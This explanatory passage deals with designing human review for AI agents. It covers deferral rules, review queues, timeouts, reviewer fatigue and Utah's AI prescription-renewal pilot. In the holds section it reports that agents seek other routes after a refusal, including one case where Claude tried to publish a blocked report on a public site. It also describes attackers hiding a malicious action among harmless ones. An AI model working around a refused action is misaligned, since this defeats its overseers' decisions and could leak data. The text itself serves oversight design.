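The fixed list should set the minimum level of review, and the score and the agent should only be able to add to it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) has a rule of this kind, which sends an action to a person if its chance of success is too low, if it is irreversible, or if it costs more than the agent may spend alone. Because any one of these conditions is enough, an agent that overestimates its chance of success must still send irreversible or over-limit actions to a person.

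*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) similarly allows a risk score to add an approval step or extra logging to an action that the rules permit, but not to override a prohibition. The minimum also has to be outside the agent's control. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, enforce limits and human checkpoints in the surrounding software, so neither depends on any agent's self-restraint.

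Extra review should sometimes happen without delaying the action. If a bank's agent freezes cards that seem stolen, the list should put the freeze before any review. The score or the agent may then add a phone call to a person, but neither may hold up the freeze. Otherwise, a thief who could trigger a false alarm could keep spending overnight. An agent that believes an order is urgent may ask for a faster review, but may not skip it.

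### A deferral rule for a purchasing agent

Suppose a small manufacturer has an agent that orders parts and office supplies. A buyer reviews orders at 10:00 and 15:00 on working days, and the finance manager is on call. The amounts are invented, and a real company would set them based on how much it costs to delay or undo an order.

| Action | Minimum review |
|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details or the agent's own limits | Blocked, so a person has to do it |
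| Search catalogues, compare prices or save a draft order | None, apart from random checks |
| Order from a supplier the company has not approved for that item | Hold |
| Order for delivery to an address that isn't the company's | Hold |
| Sign up for a subscription or other continuing contract | Hold |
| Order that brings the week's total with that supplier above €2,000 | Hold |
| Order whose free cancellation ends less than two hours after the next review session begins | Hold |
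| Any other order that an employee has requested | Act first, with review at the next session |
| Anything else | Hold |

The rule works as follows:

1. The software collects the price, supplier and address from the tool call, the cancellation terms from the contract, and the deadline from the employee who wants the goods. If any of these is missing, the order waits.
2. The software finds every row that fits and applies the strictest.
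3. A separate model compares the order with the employee's original request and with past orders, without seeing the agent's explanation. If it flags an order that could have gone ahead, or fails to respond, the order waits.
4. The agent can put any of its own orders on hold by asking a question. Neither the agent nor the separate model can release an order.
5. If a held order can't wait until the next session without missing its deadline, and the employee has put the cost of missing it above €200, the software calls the finance manager. A claim of urgency from the agent or the supplier counts only once the employee confirms it.
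6. If the finance manager doesn't answer within 15 minutes, the software calls a deputy. The order stays on hold.
7. If nobody has reviewed a held order after two sessions, it goes to a second buyer. After two more, the software cancels the request and tells the employee.
8. If nobody has reviewed an order that has already gone out, the software cancels it an hour before free cancellation ends and tells the employee.
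9. When a person approves a held order, the software checks the price, supplier and terms again before placing it. If any have changed, it starts again at step 1.
10. The software records which trigger applied, who decided and why. Only the head of purchasing and the finance manager, acting together, can change the rule.

Steps 6 to 8 set the timeout default, which is what happens to an action if nobody reviews it within the time limit. Here, a purchase is never approved just because nobody reviewed it in time.

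The table below applies the rule to six orders the agent proposes at 16:00 on a Thursday. The next review session is at 10:00 on Friday.

| Proposed order | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €90 of paper from the usual supplier, with free cancellation until 17:00 on Friday | No trigger applies | The agent orders now, and the buyer checks on Friday |
| The same paper for €75 from a new seller | List: unapproved supplier | Hold |
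| €1,500 of bolts, after €900 of orders from the same supplier on Tuesday | List: weekly total | Hold |
| €300 of toner, when the employee asked for paper | Separate model | Hold |
| €90 of labels, when the request doesn't give a size | The agent asks | Hold |
| A €400 pump seal that the company can't return, needed to keep production running, with the last courier at 18:00 | List, then the deadline | Call the finance manager |

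The weekly total should include orders from every copy of the agent, or two copies could split a purchase between them. The size of an order matters less when cancellation is free, because the company can usually undo a mistake. The €2,000 limit is there mainly in case a cancellation fails.

This rule covers orders but not invoice payments, which need stricter checks. PYMNTS reports that 57% of surveyed chief financial officers require two approvals or a confirming phone call for outgoing payments, and there's no good reason to require less when an agent makes the payment.

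Before switching the rule on, the company should run last quarter's orders through it and count how many would be held for review. If the buyer had to review 60 a day, she would probably start approving them without reading them. The company could then approve more suppliers in advance or negotiate longer cancellation periods. Either change would let more orders go ahead without giving the agent any say over its own review.

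## Running the review queue

A deferral rule can send the right action to the right reviewer and still fail because nobody reads the reviewer's answer. Price, Sewell and colleagues (2016), in *Minding the Gaps*, looked for such failures at San Francisco's public hospital, where gastroenterologists screen routine referrals in writing before offering an appointment. In the 13 months from November 2009, 266 referrals from the hospital's own clinics and wards did not lead to an appointment through that system.

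In 52 of the 266 cases (20%), no clinician had opened the specialist's reply. Forty of these were among the 100 referrals from outside primary care, mostly from places like wards and the emergency department. The other 12 were among the 166 referrals from primary care (7%). A ward doctor may have discharged the patient before the reply arrives.

In another 49 cases, the specialist had asked for more tests. Nineteen of these patients had the tests, but nobody updated the referral, so the specialist never got the results. The software closed any referral after 180 days without activity, whether or not anyone had dealt with the problem.

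For 75 patients, the records didn't show what became of the complaint, and 55 of them were graded as having potential for major harm. The danger is smaller than that suggests, because the grade is based on the worst thing the complaint could mean, however unlikely. Occasional rectal bleeding with a normal blood count counts as potential major harm because it might be cancer. Price and colleagues found that actual harm was rare and that none of it was clearly due to lapses in communication. That is reassuring about the patients they could trace, but any harm from a lapse is most likely to be among the 75 they couldn't.

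Clinicians use most of the advice they receive. *Primary Care Clinician Adherence to Specialist Advice in Electronic Consultation* (de Man, Moroz and colleagues, 2019) examined records from a family practice in Ottawa covering the six months after each of 291 e-consults. Clinicians followed the main recommendation in 82% of cases. They didn't follow it in 6%, often because the symptoms had gone, and the records didn't show what they did in the other 12%. The practice has clerks who fetch each reply, file it and notify the clinician, which probably helps.

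Even there, the specialist took a median of three days to reply, and the practice took a median of five more to contact the patient. One in ten of these patients waited more than 46 days. The study also excluded 11 e-consults, including two that anyone running a queue would want to count: one that took more than 60 days to answer and one in which the specialist never received the information.

Leaving out untraceable cases can make a service look better than it is. *Primary Care Psychiatry eConsults at a Rural Academic Medical Center* reports that clinicians carried out at least one recommendation in 94% of 300 e-consults. The researchers couldn't assess another 43, and if clinicians ignored the advice in all of them, the figure would be 82%.

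### Four rules for every request

Each of these failures suggests a rule for an agent's requests. The second row comes from the children's service in Ottawa that Lai and colleagues studied.

| What went wrong in the clinic | Rule for an agent's request |
|---|---|
| Nobody opened the reply | One named person owns the request until it is finished |
| The specialist was away | The request has a time limit and a deputy |
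| Software closed the case because it was old | Someone has decided beforehand what happens at the time limit |
| The patient had the tests, but the specialist never heard | The request stays open until the software confirms that the decision took effect |

Each request should belong to one person rather than a shared inbox, because everyone who uses a shared inbox can assume that someone else is reading it. When the owner goes off duty, she should hand her open requests to a named colleague. The San Francisco hospital now sends supervising doctors a quarterly list of their trainees' unopened referrals. It also blocks emergency-department referrals for many services. An agent's requests need a daily list, and the software should refuse any request whose owner won't be at work before its deadline.

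The review software has to confirm each outcome with the system that carries out the action. If a reviewer approves a refund while the payment service is down, the log may show "approved" although the customer has received nothing. The software should check with the payment service that the money was sent, and alert the owner if it wasn't. After a rejection, it should check that the payment did not go out anyway.

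### When nobody answers

If nobody has reviewed a request by its time limit, the software can pass it to another person, keep holding the action, cancel it or let it happen. The best default depends on the action, as these examples from a hotel's AI agent show.

| Timeout default | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pass to another person | Waiting is becoming expensive, and someone else can decide | Refund €900 to a guest who is standing at the desk |
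| Keep holding | Waiting costs little, and a mistake is hard to undo | Delete old photographs from the hotel's archive |
| Cancel | The action soon loses its point, or the facts behind it go out of date | Email an offer for tonight's empty rooms |
| Act | Waiting longer would cost far more than a mistake | Renew the hotel's web address for €30 before it expires at midnight |

Passing the request to a deputy is usually the best default to try first, provided the deputy has the authority to decide and can see the same record. But the deputy may not answer either, so every chain of people must end in one of the other three defaults.

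The request about the photographs can safely wait indefinitely, though a list full of old requests makes a new one easier to overlook. If the software cancels a request, it should tell whoever wanted it. Otherwise a guest who was promised a reply may keep waiting for it.

Acting by default needs the most caution, because it treats silence as approval. A fraudster could submit a request at the start of a long weekend and wait for the time limit to pass. The software should let an action go ahead at the time limit only if the company would by then allow the agent to act before review, and never for anything on the prohibited list.

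Renewing the web address passes that test late in the evening. Suppose losing the address would cost the hotel €5,000 in bookings, and there is a 5% chance the hotel no longer wants it. At noon, waiting another hour costs nothing, so the agent waits. By 23:00, nobody is due back until morning, so waiting has an expected cost of €4,750, while an unwanted renewal would waste only €30.

The time limit should fall well before the deadline. If the deputy needs two hours to respond and the renewal can take an hour, the request should reach the deputy by 21:00. If the deputy hasn't answered by 23:00, the software renews the address.

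### Why a busy reviewer is a slow one

Time limits are hard to meet when a reviewer has almost no spare time. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for requests that arrive at random and wait their turn:

average wait = *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × *m*

Here *ρ* is the share of the reviewer's time that requests take up, and *m* is her average time per request. The variability *c*² is the variance of her review times divided by *m*², so it is zero if every review takes equally long.

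A reviewer who averages six minutes per request can handle ten an hour. The table compares two queues with that average, one where every review takes exactly six minutes and one where 19 out of 20 take four minutes and the other takes 44.

| Requests per hour | Share of her time | Average wait, all reviews equal | Average wait, a few long reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
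| 8 | 80% | 12 minutes | 37 minutes |
| 9 | 90% | 27 minutes | 84 minutes |
| 9.5 | 95% | 57 minutes | 177 minutes |
| 10 | 100% | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |

The wait more than doubles when requests rise from eight an hour to nine. At 9.5, the reviewer has only three spare minutes an hour to catch up after a busy spell. If the software splits those 9.5 requests at random between two reviewers, the average wait falls from 57 minutes to under three. Moving the 44-minute cases to a separate queue would also reduce the wait for short ones.

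The formula assumes that the reviewer is always on duty. If an agent sends three requests an hour around the clock and she works from nine to five, she is busy for 90% of her shift, but 48 requests are waiting when she arrives. She clears ten an hour while three more come in, so the backlog lasts until nearly four in the afternoon. If she reads the oldest first, a request that arrives at ten waits about four hours. The software should sort the list by deadline so that a payment due at noon doesn't wait behind address corrections that came in overnight.

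Bartolucci and Vivo focus on errors that slip through review and come back as extra work. In their example, a task takes an hour by hand. Checking an AI draft takes half an hour, but 15% of drafts need long repairs later, which brings the average to 51 minutes. Even with this time saving, when one task arrives every two hours, their formula gives an average wait of 42 minutes with AI and 33 without it. AI shortens the wait only when the team is busier, with more than about three tasks arriving every four hours. These figures are illustrative, so a company would have to measure its own.

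The model also predicts that a busy reviewer will check less, even if she isn't tired or lazy. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to keep total losses down will skip drafts that seem fairly safe. In one example, as risky drafts become more common and the queue gets longer, the reviewer goes from checking any draft with more than an 11% chance of error to checking only those above 33%. When the queue grows, slowing the agent down is probably better than asking the reviewer to speed up.

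### More review with the same staff

If reviewers are short of time, sending them more cases can leave a company with fewer useful answers. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a manager choosing among four versions of a service. Software scores each case cheaply, and human auditors check some or all of them because the scores may be biased. A run succeeds if enough audits come back to pick a good version within 20,000 cases.

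The table shows how many of 200 runs succeeded. The percentages in brackets are the auditors' workload as a share of their capacity, calculated from the simulation's arrival rates and audit times.

| Cases and auditors | Audit 40% | Audit 70% | Audit everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow arrivals, two auditors | 183 (31%) | 200 (55%) | 200 (78%) |
| Fast arrivals, two auditors | 183 (57%) | 200 (100%) | 169 (143%) |
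| Fast arrivals, one auditor | 165 (114%) | 16 (200%) | 0 (286%) |

With enough auditors, checking everything worked better than checking 40%, though it cost more. With one auditor and fast arrivals, checking everything never produced an answer, and an average of about 13,000 audits were still waiting at the end of a run. Ao and colleagues were choosing between versions of a service, so a company can't use their success counts to decide what share of an agent's actions to review. But an agent's reviewer can also fall behind if actions arrive faster than she can check them, so a company should work out her workload before it adds anything to the list of actions that need approval.

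### Tired reviewers

A reviewer who keeps up with the queue may still stop reading carefully. Anthropic planted dangerous commands among its paid testers' permission requests. Early in a session, testers stopped about 17% of these commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped only about 5%. This is better evidence of carelessness than the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission requests, because a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if only 3% of requests were wrong. Many users also avoid requests altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% have either turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

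Reviewers of finished code may also be growing more lenient toward AI agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's record, approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the median delay rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Approvals of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the difference could also mean that the agents had improved, which the study can't rule out because it didn't measure code quality directly.

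Some requests are hard for even an alert reviewer to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80, the user had let the agent proceed without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a user who approves a command to run a setup script also approves whatever is inside the script.

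*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates how fatigue could affect a review rule. The study starts with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. Language models playing a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer agreed only moderately on which actions were risky, with a kappa of 0.52 (0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Human reviewers might agree more or less than the models did.

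In the simulation, the reviewer judges perfectly at first. After a set number of reviews, her reliability drops by two percentage points with each further review, until she catches only 20% of dangerous actions. Any action that the software doesn't send her goes ahead.

| Reviews before fatigue begins | Best share to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she sees everything |
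|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending her everything is worse in each case. But Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the paper acknowledges that the result follows from that assumption. Anthropic's test suggests that attention declines, but doesn't show that it follows this curve. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, and a real company could hold the overflow instead of letting it through. These limits make the 64% unsuitable to copy.

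A company can use the planted errors described earlier to measure how a reviewer's accuracy changes as she handles more requests. It needs to record how many she had already handled when each error appeared. If she catches 85% of errors in her first 30 requests of the day and 50% after that, a second reviewer should take over after 30. Sending reviewers fewer routine requests may also make attacks harder. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. The attack works 40% of the time if the software sends the reviewer 88% of routine actions, and never if it sends her 26%.

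### Working while one action waits

A hold should stop only the action awaiting review, since the agent can usually do other work in the meantime. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an agent that helps scientists run large computing jobs. By default, it can read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking, but it must always ask before submitting a job. If a job fails overnight, the agent can find the cause and prepare a corrected version for the scientist to review in the morning.

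A useful test of whether a step can go ahead is whether it would still be right if the reviewer said no. Suppose the hotel's agent is organising a conference and has asked to pay a coach company a non-refundable €3,000 deposit.

| Next step | While the deposit is on hold |
|---|---|
| Confirm the lunch menu with the kitchen | Go ahead, since lunch doesn't depend on the coach |
| Write a timetable that includes the coach | Save it as a draft |
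| Email the coach times to guests | Wait for the decision |
| Pay the company in three smaller instalments | Don't, because this is the same payment by another route |

The last row describes a real risk. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that agents are designed to look for another way when someone refuses a permission request. This is useful if the new way avoids the problem, but not if the reviewer objected to the purpose. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but a separate model blocked it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking the user for approval. To prevent a similar workaround, a hold on the deposit should cover any payment to the coach company, whatever its size.

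An agent that sends three requests an hour would send 189 between Friday evening and Monday morning, which would take almost 19 hours to review at six minutes each. The software should limit how many requests can be open at once, perhaps to 20 for this reviewer. Once the agent reaches the limit, it can do only work that needs no approval. If the reviewer rejects the deposit, the software should withdraw every request and draft that depended on it, so that she doesn't have to check timetables for a coach that hasn't been booked.

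## Moving from review before the action to review after it

A company with an overloaded reviewer can hire a second one, slow the agent down, or stop requiring prior approval for actions the agent nearly always gets right. The third option is the cheapest, but the company first needs evidence of how often the agent is right. The 2026 Singapore Consensus discusses relaxing approval requirements based on demonstrated performance. Utah has been publicly trying this since January 2026 with an AI system that renews prescriptions.

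The system belongs to Doctronic, a start-up. A patient proves her identity, photographs the label on her medicine and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent changes in her health. The software also checks a national record of prescriptions. It can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A case goes to a physician if it is complicated, if the information conflicts, or if the patient or pharmacist asks.

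### Three phases

The plan is in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both sides signed even though it is titled a draft.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it | Hold |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | Act first |
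| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Act first, mostly with no review |

In the agreement, the 250 refers to patients. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) instead reports 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and in April Deseret News (2026) reported that the system had not yet reached 250 in all nine classes. The agreement does divide its list of 192 medicines into nine classes, but its description of the phases doesn't mention them.

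The pilot's slow progress fits the press version better. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that it was still in phase one after seven months. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites company data, reported by the broadcaster KUER, showing that the system received 2,317 requests from January to September. At that rate, it had received about 1,800 by the seventh month, so it had almost certainly passed its 250th patient unless the average patient made more than seven requests. The state may have adopted a count per class after signing, or it may not be satisfied yet. Either way, the state has used the 250-patient figure as a minimum. In November, ten volunteer clinicians were still checking the company's figures for the state.

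Sources also disagree about phase two. Fierce Healthcare describes it as a check of 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires physicians to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient has one renewal, physicians would do 100 reviews under Fierce Healthcare's description and 1,000 under the agreement.

### What 250 reviews can establish

By the rule of three, the error rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 250 reviews without an error, and as high as 0.24% after 1,250. Both limits apply only to cases like those reviewed. If the 250 patients were spread evenly over nine drug classes, each class would have about 28, and the limit for any one class would be about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1.2% for every class would take 250 error-free reviews in each, or 2,250 in total.

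Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch 80% of them, 250 clean reviews are worth only 200, and the limit rises to 1.5%.

A few errors raise the limit quickly:

| Errors found in 250 reviews | Error rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 1.9% |
| 2 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 5.8% |

If nothing about the agent has changed since an error, that error still counts, and the reviewer should not restart the count and wait for 250 correct actions in a row. An agent that is wrong 1.5% of the time will eventually produce such a run by luck, after about 2,850 reviews on average.

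### 91% or 97%

In May, Utah published its review results for the first five months. Both agreement rates reported in the press come from these results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, either the first or the second physician found the renewal appropriate.

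The AI sent the remaining 28% of cases to a physician instead of recommending renewal. Physicians agreed with 69% of these escalations and called the other 31% overly cautious. For every 1,000 cases, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What physicians thought | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first physician agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | Only the second physician agreed | 43 |
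| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalated | The physician agreed | 193 |
| Escalated | The physician thought it overly cautious | 87 |

The 97% agreement rate includes renewals that a second physician accepted after the first had questioned them. Second physicians read only the questioned renewals, so their reviews could raise the rate but not lower it. If they had also read the 655 that the first physician accepted, they would probably have questioned some. The first physician's 91% is a better starting point for deciding whether to stop holding renewals. Of the remaining 9%, the more worrying renewals are those that neither physician accepted, which were 3% of the total.

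The state can reasonably defend the lower figure because its slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. Some of the 9% is therefore ordinary disagreement between doctors. But the physicians were judging whether a renewal was appropriate from the information the AI had gathered, so two of them could agree and both be wrong if, for example, neither had seen the patient's last kidney test.

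The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. In the company's later data, both physicians disagreed with the AI on 13 renewals with safety concerns. The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests. If the 13 were among those it completed, they make up more than 2% of them, close to the 3% in the May results.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, in an update after about three months, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the reported disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The company also reports no adverse events. But with fewer than 600 completed renewals, zero events is compatible with a true rate of 0.5% or slightly more.

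A bigger problem with using the absence of harm as evidence for phase two is that, during phase one, a physician could stop a bad renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The absence of harm therefore can't show what would have happened with the AI alone. The physicians' objections are more useful, because they identify renewals that would have gone out if a physician hadn't stopped them.

### What the medical board objected to

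On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. They also complained that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the board's chair had said at an earlier meeting that he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths".

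The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the system had to show consistent safety in phase one before phase two could begin, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot.

The first point is an argument for keeping the hold, but the board was objecting to a programme designed to remove it. The second would be a good answer if the agreement defined consistent safety, but it doesn't. The agreement lists what to measure in each phase, including the AI's approval rate and how often it agrees with physicians, but sets no pass marks, so nobody outside the state can tell whether 91% is a pass.

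The state made a better case in May, in a memorandum from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026). It compared the AI with ordinary practice instead of with a careful doctor who has the full record. Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days in some cases without the prescriber's authorisation, and clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review. About 22% of adults in the state have no primary-care provider. Holding a renewal also carries risk, because a patient may run out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment.

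However, the memorandum acknowledges that a patient's history matters most in long-term illness, and that a record of dispensed drugs contains no kidney tests or blood-pressure readings. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers writing in *JAMA Internal Medicine* on how this limits the AI's escalations: "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." The state chose to encourage patients to share their health records but not to require it, reasoning that the list of medicines already left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the memorandum also calls for blood tests for a drug on the list.

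Members of the medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs in the pilot, and the memorandum proposed tighter terms for several of them in response.

| Medicine | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding before each refill, supply 30 days at first, and require current laboratory results and a physician visit at about day 90 |
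| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90 |
| Long-term prednisone, a steroid | Require a physician visit at day 60, then every three months |

The state's slides confirm that one drug is no longer on the list. Tightening the rules drug by drug is better than either position in the April letters, because concern about flecainide is no reason to delay someone's allergy tablets.

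People who knew the drugs spotted the problem by reading the list. Measuring how often the physicians agreed would not have revealed it, because the agreement puts flecainide in the same class as more than 40 other cardiovascular medicines, including common statins and blood-pressure tablets. There could have been 250 clean reviews in that class without any requests for flecainide.

### When the count starts again

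A run of correct renewals is weak evidence about rare, serious harms. If one renewal in 10,000 causes a serious bleed that a physician would have prevented, there is an 88% chance that 1,250 reviews will include no such case. A service could therefore pass both phases without one and then cause about ten a year if it renewed 100,000 prescriptions annually. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 reviews without such a bleed, so the memorandum's questions about bleeding and its shorter supplies are a better safeguard than a longer phase one.

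Each new type of case needs its own count of reviewed cases. Doctronic left injectable drugs off its first list for safety, and hopes to add medicines such as GLP-1 drugs, used for diabetes, once the system has proved safe. Correct statin renewals, however many, would be little evidence that the system can handle those drugs. Utah has also approved three more healthcare pilots that could eventually operate without human review, according to Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*. Each of these pilots also needs to start its own count from zero.

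When the software changes, the count restarts, even for cases that look familiar. Doctronic's co-founder Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, given how many escalations physicians had found overly cautious. In the table above, perfect tuning would approve 87 more cases per 1,000 and leave the other 193 with physicians, but real tuning will also approve some of the 193. The 91% does not cover any of the newly approved cases, because the old version had declined to approve them. The state seems to understand the danger. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes its view that reducing overcaution would improve access, "but we aren't rushing to see that happen".

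After a restart, the company can run the new version on the old cases and have physicians read only those where its decision differs. If it decides 1,200 of 1,250 cases the same way, they have 50 to read. This replay can't test everything, because the new version may ask patients different questions and so work from different answers. A new holding period is therefore still necessary, but it can be shorter.

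### Discharging a patient for good

DERM, an AI system from the British company Skin Analytics, raises a problem that prescription renewals mostly avoid. It assesses magnified photographs of skin lesions in the English NHS, and patients whose lesions look benign can go home without an appointment. In some arrangements a dermatologist checks the photographs first, which is called a second read, but in others nobody does. In 2025 NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies, conditionally recommended DERM for use while hospitals collect more evidence.

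A discharge waits while it gets a second read. If a service removes that step, the patient leaves and no later event forces anyone to look at the case again. A renewal lasts at most 90 days, after which a person or system has to reconsider the patient, but a discharge has no end date. The service therefore has to search for mistaken discharges itself.

A service can review the AI's discharges afterwards in two ways. A dermatologist can read a random sample of discharged patients' photographs within days, which quickly reveals a fault in the software but not a cancer that the photograph fails to show. The service can also search cancer records a year later for patients it discharged. That search finds some of the cancers that both the AI and the dermatologist missed, but it assesses the software as it was a year earlier. If the developer updates DERM every six months, the search will always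 be at least one version behind. A service needs both checks, and should not count a discharge as correct merely because the dermatologist agreed with it.

To show that no more than one discharged patient in 1,000 has a cancer, the service would have to follow 3,000 of them and find no cancers.

The second read stays in place for patients with black or brown skin. Skin-cancer research has included relatively few of them, so a good overall record may not show much about how well the software works for them. If they made up 5% of 1,250 clean reviews, there would be about 62 such patients, and the upper limit on their error rate would be 4.8%, twenty times the overall figure. Keeping the second read for them while relaxing it for others is fairer than exposing them to an untested system. But they wait longer, so the service should be collecting the evidence needed to end the second read.

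### How many reviews an agent needs

Utah's 250 and 1,000 are round numbers, and the agreement doesn't explain them. A company can do better by working backwards from the costs. The earlier rule was to act first when *p* × *s* × (*H*(*L*) + *R*) is less than *c*(*L*), where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong and *s* is the catch rate. A reviewer finds an error in a share *p* × *s* of the actions she reads. If she finds none in *n* reviews, that share is at most about 3/*n*. The company can therefore stop holding the action once

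*n* > 3 × (*H*(*L*) + *R*) / *c*(*L*)

The reviewer's catch rate cancels out of the comparison between review before and after the action, provided she is equally good at both. The company still needs to measure that rate, because its error count leaves out the errors she can't see.

Moving from reading everything afterwards to reading a sample is a separate decision. By then the action has already happened, so what matters is the extra harm when nobody ever corrects a mistake. If reading one case costs *k*, the company can switch to a sample once

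*n* > 3 × (H-total − *H*(*L*) − *R*) / *k*

Suppose a housing association has an AI agent that answers tenants' repair requests. When a request needs no visit, the agent sends the tenant instructions and closes it. If it closes a request by mistake, the fault remains until someone reopens the request. Reading one case costs €2, an invented figure.

| Request | Harm before next-day review, plus cost of undoing | Cost of holding for a day | Clean reviews before acting first | Extra harm if nobody notices | Clean reviews before sampling |
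|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap | €40 | €1 | 120 | €300 | 450 |
| Heating that has cut out | €200 | €4 | 150 | €600 | 900 |
| Electrical fault | €6,000 | €4 | 4,500 | €20,000 | 30,000 |

With 60 tap requests a month, the association could stop holding them for review after two months and stop reading every one after about eight. At the same volume, it would have to hold electrical fault requests for more than six years, so it should plan on reviewing them permanently. Responding to a reported gas smell belongs on the list of actions the agent may never take alone, whatever its record.

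The count is only one condition. Before any type of request leaves the hold stage, the association should also:

- measure the catch rate with planted errors
- reopen a few wrongly closed requests as a test, and time how long it takes for a repairer to be booked
- ask an electrician and a heating engineer to read the list of request types and name any that don't belong with the rest, as the boards' members did with flecainide
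- have someone try to trick the agent, since ordinary requests contain few attacks (a test of this kind found potential weaknesses in Doctronic's system)
- write down the pass marks before looking at the results.

### Keeping the audit fresh

A percentage is a poor way to set the size of the later sample. Doctronic's AI completed fewer than 67 renewals a month on average, so a 10% sample would be six or seven cases. If an update made 2% of renewals wrong, a sample of seven would include a wrong one only 13% of the time. A 95% chance of including one takes about 150 cases, as with the whole-run readings. These odds barely depend on how many renewals the service handles, so a small service has to read a much larger share of its cases than a big one. At Doctronic's volume, reading every renewal would be sensible.

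The sample should also cover each type of case. A random sample of 150 repair requests might include only three electrical faults, so the association should draw a separate sample for each type and read more of the rare and dangerous ones.

Reviews also go out of date. If the agent's model changed in June, the 900 clean reviews from the spring are of a different agent. The simplest approach is to store the model, instruction and tool versions with every review, and to count only reviews that match the current versions. Even without an update, tenants' requests change in winter, so a clean record on heating cases in July should not justify reading fewer of them in December.

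### When to put the hold back

Utah can cancel its agreement at any time and for any reason. That is useful in an emergency, but a company also needs smaller steps that take effect without a meeting.

| Trigger | What goes back on hold | When the hold can end |
|---|---|---|
| One severe error, or one that someone stopped by luck | That type of request, for every copy of the agent | Someone has found the cause and the corrected agent has passed a new count |
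| Two errors in the latest 100 reviews of one type | That type of request | The error rate is below the limit again, counting the old errors unless the agent has changed |
| A new model, new instructions or a changed tool | Every type it could affect | Reviewers have read the cases where the old and new versions differ, and a short run of live ones |
| A request unlike those in the record | That request | A person has decided it, and the new type has its own count |
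| A failed undo test | Every type that relies on that undo | The test passes |
| An audit that is more than two weeks late | Every type in that audit | Someone has done the reading |

The second trigger will sometimes give a false alarm. Two or more errors turn up in 100 reviews about 9% of the time if the true error rate is 0.5%, and 96% of the time if it has risen to 5%. A false alarm means a few weeks of extra waiting for tenants with dripping taps, which seems acceptable. If the same result occurs for electrical faults, which never left the hold stage, the association should take that work away from the agent.

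Managers will probably want to drop the trigger for late audits more than any other. Without it, reviews postponed during a busy month may never happen, and the lack of reported errors then looks like good performance.

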